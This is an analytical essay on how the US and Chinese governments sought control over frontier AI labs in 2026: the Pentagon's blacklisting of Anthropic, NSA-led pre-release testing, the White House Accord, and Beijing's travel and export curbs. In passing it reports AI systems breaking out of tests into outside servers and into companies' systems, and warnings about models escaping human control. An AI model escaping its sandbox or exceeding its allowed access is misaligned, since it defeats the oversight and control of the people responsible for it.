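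The request for a rehearing was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee a different result. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal the California ruling.

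Unless a higher court rules otherwise, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the military. Lin's ruling blocks the broader measures, including Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

### Effects on other companies

Excluding Anthropic can affect companies that the law doesn't cover. In the California case, the Justice Department said that the 2010 designation wouldn't stop military contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even as a general tool to write software for a national-security system, according to the legal update *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Yet after the September ruling on the other statute, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according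 to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That could be sensible advice for a contractor that earns most of its money from the Pentagon, even if the law allows it to keep using Claude.

Before any court ruled, more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One of its partners also switched to a competing model for non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

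OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. His January strategy required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so a rival signing a new contract would have had to accept the clause or get an exception.

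Employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. So a company that accepts the Pentagon's terms may still have trouble persuading its own researchers to do the work.

### The NSA's use of Mythos

In March, the Pentagon ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at the latest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Despite this order, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos, by mid-April, and so had NASA, according to news reports that Lin cited.

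Lin saw the government's interest in Mythos as further evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage. But the NSA may have better means of checking a model than an ordinary military unit has, or it may have decided that a rare ability was worth some risk. It also had a particular use for Mythos, since it was reportedly looking for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Whatever its reasons, the NSA, an agency inside the Pentagon, valued the model enough to work with a supplier that Hegseth had publicly denounced.

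### Exclusion and the takeover forecasts

The Cairo Review interprets the dispute as a struggle over who sets the boundary between lawful use and safe use. It expects the state's position to harden once a model becomes strategically indispensable. The Pentagon's conduct before the deadline fits this view well. It rejected limits on uses it said it didn't want, and threatened a leading American company over those limits.

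Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a serious argument for its position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but argues that the military can't operate with confidence if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. His argument is strongest if the supplier is essential, because the military could otherwise stop using the company.

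Events after the deadline fit the forecasts less well. Hegseth had raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic to serve the military, but he stopped buying from it instead. The leading forecasts describe the state drawing a useful lab closer through a merger, a larger contract or heavier regulation. None of them made excluding a lab a main step. The Cairo Review essay does discuss refusals by companies, but it appeared after Anthropic's refusal.

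Excluding Anthropic was easier for the Pentagon than forcing it to comply, given the doubts about using the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon didn't need to control the company because it could replace Claude with other suppliers' models. Punishing Anthropic also showed its competitors that they could be punished for refusing.

The dispute is evidence that the Pentagon resists terms set by a supplier, at least for its own use of a model, but much weaker evidence that it will take over companies that set them. The designation gave the Pentagon none of the powers that would amount to a takeover. Anthropic continued to choose what it trained and, until the Commerce Department's order in June, which models it released.

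Mythos shows how this could change when a model is hard to replace. In April, officials sought access to it through meetings and negotiation, which they could do partly because Anthropic was willing to work with them on defending networks. No company has yet refused to supply a model that the military considered essential and couldn't get elsewhere. The merged lab that Aschenbrenner predicts would make such a standoff more likely. If officials rejected its terms, excluding it would mean giving up the best AI in the country, so they would have a much stronger reason to compel it by law.

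## How testing of new models moved toward the NSA

While the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over contract terms, officials were arguing about which agency should test new models before release. At the start of 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing unit, had that job. By the end of the summer, the NSA had taken the lead in testing models' hacking ability, and in October an intelligence official took charge of the president's AI task force.

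### A small civilian tester

The Biden administration created CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, a measurement laboratory rather than a regulator. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, according to the Miami Herald. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, bringing the number of voluntary agreements to five.

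A company could show CAISI an unreleased model without much fear, because CAISI couldn't punish the company. But Transformer points out that nobody in the government or at the companies has to act on what CAISI finds.

CAISI also had only about $15 million in 2026, including $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. That may understate CAISI's work, since a company can fix a problem without saying who noticed it. Transformer also reports that many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington. The staff include Paul Christiano, who once led research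 at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

Politics weakened CAISI further. In April the White House removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and the administration's dislike of the company was reportedly part of the reason. By May, Chris Fall was running the center.

### The plans of May 2026

Alarm over Mythos Preview led the Trump administration to look for a stronger tester of AI models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in early May that the National Cyber Director's office was discussing a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments. Later that month the plan had become an executive order on voluntary testing with a role for the NSA. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate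 models, and Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) concluded that the White House seemed to prefer the spy agencies.

The NSA's hacking experience qualifies it to test models, because its staff can compare a model's attacks with secret methods that CAISI's testers may never have seen. But a developer that hands over a model has to trust a spy agency to use it only for testing.

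Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the signing that day. He didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of" America's lead in AI, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). Twelve days later he signed a revised version that kept the NSA's role.

### Section 3 of the June order

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave three departments 60 days to set up the testing system: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, and several White House officials. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

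The three departments first had to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order then makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding whether a model is covered, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials from the Department of War. The order doesn't list Commerce among those the director must consult.

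The phrase "such a determination" could mean choosing the threshold or deciding which models cross it. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, instead interpreted the director's power as deciding when to share results with developers (Budd 2026). The usual reading is that the director decides which models are covered. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the NSA does so "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", Breaking Defense reported. The order tells officials to share assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn its model's score.

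The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the ladder of control, is training a model that it plans to give to a few banks and software makers in March and to the public in June. Under the framework, Larkfield can ask whether the model will be covered. If it will, Larkfield can give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to "other trusted partners", in this case the banks and software makers. Officials could therefore see the model four months before the public does. Larkfield can also work with officials to choose the partners.

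The order calls for this access to come with suitable protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and with limits on use. Those limits matter a good deal when the tester is the NSA, but the order leaves the details to the framework.

Being covered doesn't require Larkfield to do anything. If it declines the program, it can release the model in March as planned. The label could still affect its business. A hospital might hesitate to install a model that the NSA considers dangerous, or a bank might want it for that reason. Another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

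The section ends with a provision that nothing in "this section" authorizes a mandatory license, but it did not change the powers Congress had granted in other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, under export law, to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses the testing system it sets up, which includes secret benchmarks and a review window before release. A compulsory system would be easier to start later because the tests, the threshold and the trained staff would already exist, though Congress would probably still have to authorize it. The threshold is based on hacking ability, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall below it.

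### The halt to CAISI's public reports

A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. The Journal described the halt as a pause while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo relayed the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Secrecy makes some sense for hacking results, because attackers could learn what to try from a detailed report on what a model can break. It makes less sense for much of what CAISI had been publishing, such as its May 1 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and its earlier warnings to American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

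Budd raised this in his letter of June 26. He praised the NSA's expertise and didn't ask the White House to take the work away from it. He wanted CAISI to continue alongside the agency and to publish "to the extent possible", so that researchers outside the government could build on its findings. In August a House Democrat, Khanna (2026), made a sharper point, reminding the Commerce Department that under Trump's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and, as appropriate, publish the results. Publishing those results seems unlikely to help hackers.

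### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

In late June, after Trump had signed the order but before the framework existed, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Officials later approved a wider release. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the delay and the approval.

A first release to selected partners is close to what section 3 describes. The section lets officials examine a model and help choose its early users, but it doesn't require their approval for the public release. OpenAI could have refused to wait, though it would have risked an order like the one Anthropic had just received.

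So the government had some release control (the third rung of the ladder) over GPT-5.6 without a rule or a formal order. This kind of control depends on how frightened the company is. It also lacks one thing a testing framework is supposed to supply, a published standard that the next developer could aim for.

### The unpublished August framework

The White House finished the framework in early August, a few weeks after AI agents broke into companies' systems, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It kept the text confidential, and on September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. In a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups objected to a secret process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

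Some of the contents became public anyway. The White House told developers that the program would leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference the same day that he wanted the world to adopt American open models. Leaving these models out spares their developers a delay, but it is an odd gap in a security program, because a company can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, whereas it can switch off one that runs on its own servers.

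Before the White House finished the framework, Transformer relayed reports that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in it. The framework's text is secret, so outsiders can't easily check this. The NSA's role is easier to see. In late August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but he didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Defense One describes the agency as having a leading role in the administration's AI policy and reports that it was talking extensively with frontier companies. This suggests the NSA can't simply order companies to hand over their models, since it would have less need to persuade them if it could.

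### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft, one of the five companies with a CAISI testing agreement, didn't sign.

The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

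1. Controls that watch a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, covering hacking, biological and chemical risks.
2. A team inside the company that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

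The first layer should also keep models from accidentally getting into other people's computers. Anthropic had reported four such cases, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

None of the four layers gives a task to the NSA or CAISI. The auditors work for the company, and their reports go to its board. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read its terms the same way. The accord creates no legal duty, although the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

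This is much closer to the way public companies control their accounts than to a weapons program. A company keeps internal controls over its books, an internal team checks them, an outside firm audits them, and a board committee reads the results. In that system, however, the law requires the audit, and a regulator can punish a company that publishes false accounts.

### The Super Intelligence Force

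Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes a four-member team that coordinates the government's work on AI. Clayton's three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist whom Trump had picked to run the federal personnel office.

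Clayton's background is in law and financial regulation, though his job title makes the task force look like an intelligence operation. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, in Trump's first term. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, he may let the AI industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. He would know this arrangement from the commission, which supervises a similar organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers and fines its members.

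The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to do its work. It also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. The report has three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). If the White House had wanted a purely secret assessment, it could have asked the intelligence agencies that Clayton already coordinates.

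On December 3, the task force met the six companies, and the White House announced dates for the accord's promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
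| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping its promises |

The promises remain voluntary, though their deadlines make them easier to check. The public will soon be able to ask whether each company has an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, the companies only "aim" to hold the board meetings, and the standards due in January are each company's own.

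### CAISI at the end of 2026

CAISI lost influence during the year but kept working. Anthropic says the center tested Fable 5's safeguards in June. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that CAISI's parent agency started a testing platform in July that grades models on data their developers haven't seen.

On October 28, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership with CAISI (now abbreviated CAISSI) that began in February 2025 (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The benchmark contains 600 chemistry questions, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis, whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale keeps the questions secret so that models can't learn them in advance.

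Scale tested about 30 frontier models. On average they answered around half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The government chose chemistry as DualChem's subject, which is consistent with the NSA measuring hacking and CAISI working on other dangers. DualChem shows that the White House hadn't ended civilian testing, but not that CAISI is free to publish its own reviews again, because Scale released the benchmark and the results. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, said the government had to make the policy decisions.

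Some members of Congress want to strengthen CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in late June, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A larger draft bill would authorize $100 million and have CAISI license the outside organizations that audit frontier models. The smaller bill would also require a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers had discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War. A move to the Department of War would put the main civilian tester inside a security agency, even if its tests stayed the same.

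### Who decides what in December 2026

| Decision | Who makes it | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is a covered frontier model | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | Ask for an early answer, but not opt out |
| Whether the government gets early access | The developer | Decline |
| Who else gets early access | The developer, with advice from officials if it joins the program | Ignore the advice, at some risk |
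| Whether CAISI tests a model | The developer and CAISI | Decline |
| Whether the public gets a model | The developer, unless the Commerce Department restricts exports | Sue, probably after the damage |
| Who audits a company's safety controls | The company | Choose its own auditor |
| What the company trains | The company | Refuse official requests, such as the NSA's reported one about cryptography |
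| What the government does next | Trump, with advice from his staff and the task force | Lobby |

People who think intelligence agencies now lead can point to the first row and to Clayton. The NSA has a permanent job that no security agency had a year earlier, and outsiders can't inspect the tests it uses. The White House stopped the civilian tester from publishing just as the NSA's work began. The reported pause in cryptography research goes further, because the NSA itself asked the companies to stop.

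The roles of other officials make that view hard to accept for frontier AI as a whole. Trump himself called off the first signing ceremony. Bessent, Wiles and Sacks had more say over Anthropic's models in June than any intelligence chief is known to have had, and a civilian department signed the order. White House staff told developers which models the testing program would cover. Clayton's task force reports to Trump and the chief of staff, and so far it has produced only a set of dates for hiring private auditors. Even the June order puts the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and the NSA is only one of the agencies it consults.

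The NSA's advice could still decide a case even if no order names the agency, because a White House official who can't judge a hacking test has to rely on someone who can. That influence would be hard to see from outside, and the agency's reported lobbying before the Fable 5 order may be an example. But officials could also overrule the agency, which they couldn't do if its findings were legally binding. Based on public evidence, the NSA has taken over measuring one dangerous ability, while the White House decides how to respond to the results and the companies make most of the everyday choices.

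A fairly small change could alter that. If the task force recommended in February that developers be required to get the NSA's agreement before releasing a covered frontier model, and Congress passed such a law, the director's classified threshold would become a barrier to entering the market.

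## China's tightening hold on its AI companies

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The assessors mainly check the model's answers on political subjects. This requirement is release control on the ladder of control, and Beijing imposed it almost three years before Washington cut off Fable 5.

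The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. Most of the controls Beijing added in 2026 govern whether researchers, companies and model weights may leave China.

### The older instruments

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organization in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to support the organization's activities. At a private company, the organization seldom has formal power over products or hiring, but officials can use it to pass on their wishes and learn what the company is planning.

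The state can also buy a small stake with special rights, the Chinese version of a golden share. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The other two can outvote that director, who still sees the company's plans early enough to object.

Data and security reviews can seriously harm a company. When the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York in June 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a review within days and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the next month the CAC fined it about $1.2 billion.

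China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law". Lawyers disagree about how much this lets an intelligence officer demand. No Chinese AI company has said publicly that it received such a demand, but the same law requires people to keep intelligence work secret, so this is weak evidence that no demands were made.

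The state also controls much of China's computing power. The Cairo Review essay describes how the agency overseeing the country's largest state-owned companies is pushing them to build more computing capacity, while the current five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services and a national system to monitor and direct capacity. A lab short of chips would find it hard to refuse access to a state data center. Officials could then favor the labs that do what they want, without issuing an order like one under the Defense Production Act.

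### Researchers who need permission to travel

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists and by executives of state-owned companies. In 2025, officials told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States but did not ban it. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported on May 26, 2026 that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval for any trip abroad. Officials were choosing people by their importance to the country as well as by rank or employer. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that the controls began at DeepSeek and that companies were asking top engineers to hand over their passports.

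In September the authorities extended the travel restrictions to the families of some AI and chip executives, who have a strong reason to return if their families stay in China. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of another Bloomberg report, says that these executives' spouses and children now need permission even for short trips.

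People need these informal approvals even if they have broken no rules. Under a separate regulation that took effect on September 15, the government can stop citizens from leaving if they violate technology-export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (Ning Zhou, *China's new exit and entry regulation*, 2026). Bans for some other offenses last from six months to three years, but the regulation sets no time limit for this one. Officials can also cite national security to withhold notice of a ban, so an engineer might learn of it at the airport. The CAC has tried to reassure the public that the regulation won't affect ordinary travelers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

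Aschenbrenner expected American researchers to accept limits on their freedom to leave once they joined a secret government project. Beijing has imposed such limits on some of its own researchers without creating a similar project. Those researchers still work for competing companies, whereas in AI 2027 China merges researchers into one group.

The curbs may also drive away some of the people they are meant to keep. Bloomberg points out that an engineer who wants an international career now has a reason to leave early, before becoming important enough to be put on the list.

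### The Manus deal

Manus, a startup with Chinese founders, makes an AI agent that can do market research or write an app by itself. It moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, cut its staff in China and focused on foreign customers. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion.

Tech Newsday's *China blocks Meta’s $2B AI acquisition, orders deal unwind* (2026) reports that China's commerce authorities began examining whether Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus complied with export controls and rules on overseas investment. During the investigation, officials barred two of the co-founders from leaving the country. On April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. Its statement was one line long and did not mention Meta, according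 to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026).

Beijing's order to undo an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one came from an office that reviews foreign investment in China under rules from 2021. Those rules cover indirect investments, and they count a buyer as having control if it can materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. A full review can take 105 business days, or longer in special cases, and can end with an order to restore everything to its earlier state.

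In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou (2026) thinks officials gave more weight to the company's Chinese-developed technology, Chinese founders and engineers, and data connected to China than to its Singapore address. He also suspects that they saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade regulation. The NDRC gave no reasons, so Zhou is inferring them, but his explanation fits what officials did next. The travel ban on the founders also gave Beijing practical leverage over the company, however strong Meta's legal argument was.

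Before the order, the NDRC had told several firms to refuse American money unless the government approved it. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) names Moonshot AI among them. Quartz (2026) adds the startup StepFun and says ByteDance would need approval before American investors took part in sales of its existing shares.

China's new regulations on outbound investment took effect on July 1. The Jerusalem Post describes them as the first comprehensive legal basis for forcing companies to unwind completed overseas deals. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* quotes provisions in the regulations against sending technical staff abroad, or giving technical guidance across borders, in connection with prohibited exports. Pillsbury, a law firm, lists fines and forced sales among the penalties.

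In both the Manus and Fable 5 cases, officials acted quickly on legal authority that could be challenged. The Chinese government had clearer rules in force about two months later, while the US Congress still hasn't settled whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

### Model weights and foreign users

Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, which has won them users around the world. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) cites research by MIT and the AI platform Hugging Face in which Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of global downloads over a year, against 15.8% for American ones. Beijing now wants more control over these exports. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) cites an early July Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had spent a month in meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign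 access to their best models, including unreleased ones. Fortune (2026) adds that the talks covered both open and closed models, and that leaking the technology might become a national security offense.

On October 16 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply to running a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to foreigners sending requests to a model that stays in China. The June order to Anthropic, by contrast, restricted foreigners' use of the service. The Chinese proposal is easier to defend as a control on technology because it applies to the model itself.

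EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies must already register some transfers in advance while the government finishes its list of controlled technologies. The burden seems light so far. On October 22, six days after the requirement began, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

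China's draft export controls would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). But a good general-purpose model can do both. The Chinese commentator 周 reports in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026) that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. If officials applied the draft strictly to whole models, they would have to stop companies from publishing some of the best ones.

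### Civilian agencies with security reasons

| Body | What it is | Known role |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Internet regulator, also a party office | Registers public AI services and reviews data security |
| NDRC | Civilian planning agency | Blocked the Manus sale, screens American investment and promotes the AI law |
| Commerce Ministry | Civilian ministry | Drafts export controls, helps lead investment reviews and met the labs about foreign access |
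| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence service | Can demand assistance and bar some citizens from leaving, but has no confirmed part in the 2026 measures |

On the public record, civilian agencies took the lead in 2026. The NDRC and the Commerce Ministry run the reviews of foreign investment, and Haynes Boone's *China’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) says they will also jointly lead the new security reviews of outbound investment. The travel curbs are the main uncertainty, because Bloomberg's sources didn't name the agencies that decide who is listed. The Ministry of State Security is an obvious candidate, because since 2023 the Counter-Espionage Law has allowed it to keep citizens in the country if their departure might harm national security.

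The distinction between civilian and security agencies is also less informative in China than in the United States, because Party leaders direct both and can have a planning agency carry out a decision they made for intelligence reasons. There is no public sign that the army or the Ministry of State Security has displaced the other agencies.

### The planned AI law and the Qiushi essay

China has no single national AI law, as 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in early November. On November 3 the NDRC official Wang Ruomeng said the government would speed up work on one and set safety standards for every stage of a model's life, from data and training to use. Developers and operators would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. In return they would get transition periods and industry-specific "sandboxes", where companies can test products under looser rules. The NDRC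 had already promised in July to speed up the law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), so the November announcement is weak evidence that a law is close.

The measures Wang announced look like ordinary regulation of an industry the government wants to grow, with compulsory reporting added. None of them would move the labs into a security agency.

Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much darker essay under the name 青原 (Qing Yuan). *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. It also warns that military AI shortens the time commanders have to decide, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

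In July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers, the journal's website had already published 钟's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), which blamed an American approach that puts the market ahead of safety. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar official warnings about losing control of AI. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, has reason to welcome such statements.

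Officials who believe the *Qiushi* essay would have a motive to control the labs, much as American officials did after Mythos Preview. But the essay proposes international cooperation as the remedy, and it criticizes unnamed countries, plainly meaning the United States, for treating everything about AI as a security matter. An article arguing for the army to take over Chinese labs would undercut that criticism.

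### Why Beijing might steer and not seize

The Cairo Review essay argues that Beijing has little reason to nationalize its AI companies because it can already get so much from them. It predicts that the state will surround the labs with public data centers, standards, contracts and required evaluations but leave them formally independent. Seizure could make the labs less useful, because engineers might quit and those who stayed would have to satisfy officials before trying anything new. China's policy documents promise better pay, easier movement between companies and institutes, and support for private firms, which suggests that party leaders see the danger.

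This is a good argument against buying out DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that Beijing will be careful. Party leaders accepted heavy losses at China's internet companies during the regulatory campaign that began in late 2020, and the travel curbs already make AI jobs in China less attractive. According to the essay itself, the main Chinese risk is gradual over-control.

It also gives five conditions under which Beijing would consider harsher measures. The right-hand column compares them with events up to December 2026.

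| Condition | Closest event so far |
|---|---|
| An indispensable lab resists state guidance | No public case |
| A Chinese model causes a major safety or political incident | None known on that scale |
| War, a crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten access to computing power | American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, but no war |
| American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms with other priorities | Arguably Mythos Preview and its successors |
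| Labs rely on foreign computing power or capital in ways Beijing can't accept | The April limits on American investment |

Even then, the essay predicts that Beijing will try tighter licensing, compulsory government access and restrictions on overseas use before it takes ownership. The talks on foreign access and the October draft came within months of the essay, so its forecast has been fairly accurate about Beijing's methods so far.

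### Are the companies already under state control?

Many American analysts would say it is too late to ask whether the Chinese state will seize its AI companies. They consider a company private in name only if its staff need permission to travel, its investors need approval and its directors may include a state appointee. Events in 2026, including Manus's failed attempt to leave China, strengthened the case for this view.

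Beijing can stop a lab from doing almost anything, but the companies still compete with one another, and there is no public evidence that officials choose what they train. The state's power also doesn't guarantee that it knows what the companies are doing. The InternetUA summary mentions a report that the CAC was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Claude, Anthropic's model. A regulator in full control of the two companies wouldn't need to investigate something so basic.

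The evidence on military ties is also mixed. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on an export blacklist for allegedly helping to modernize China's armed forces, which the company denied. That June a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped the Chinese military and intelligence services, but outsiders couldn't check the claim. Reuters also reported that Norinco, a state arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI. Norinco could have used the AI without DeepSeek's help, because anyone can download the model's weights.

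The Cairo Review essay finds no evidence that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in the military industry, and says that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. Anthropic's work became public through the American press and courts. A similar Chinese arrangement could stay secret for years, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think that none exists.

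### How each government reads the other

The Cairo Review essay warns that each government can mistake the other's controls for preparations for war. Chinese analysts cite Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, the engineers at the NSA and a former NSA director's seat on OpenAI's board as evidence that the American labs already belong to a national-security project. American analysts draw the same conclusion about DeepSeek from China's party committees and travel curbs.

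Some Chinese accounts are more careful. 周 describes the United States as abandoning its hands-off policy, and reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent encouraged leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5% of their shares into a vehicle chosen by the government. But 周 also sees deep conflict within the American government over who controls AI, based on the Pentagon's use of AI in operations against Iran together with its blacklisting of Anthropic, and this view is close to what the court records show.

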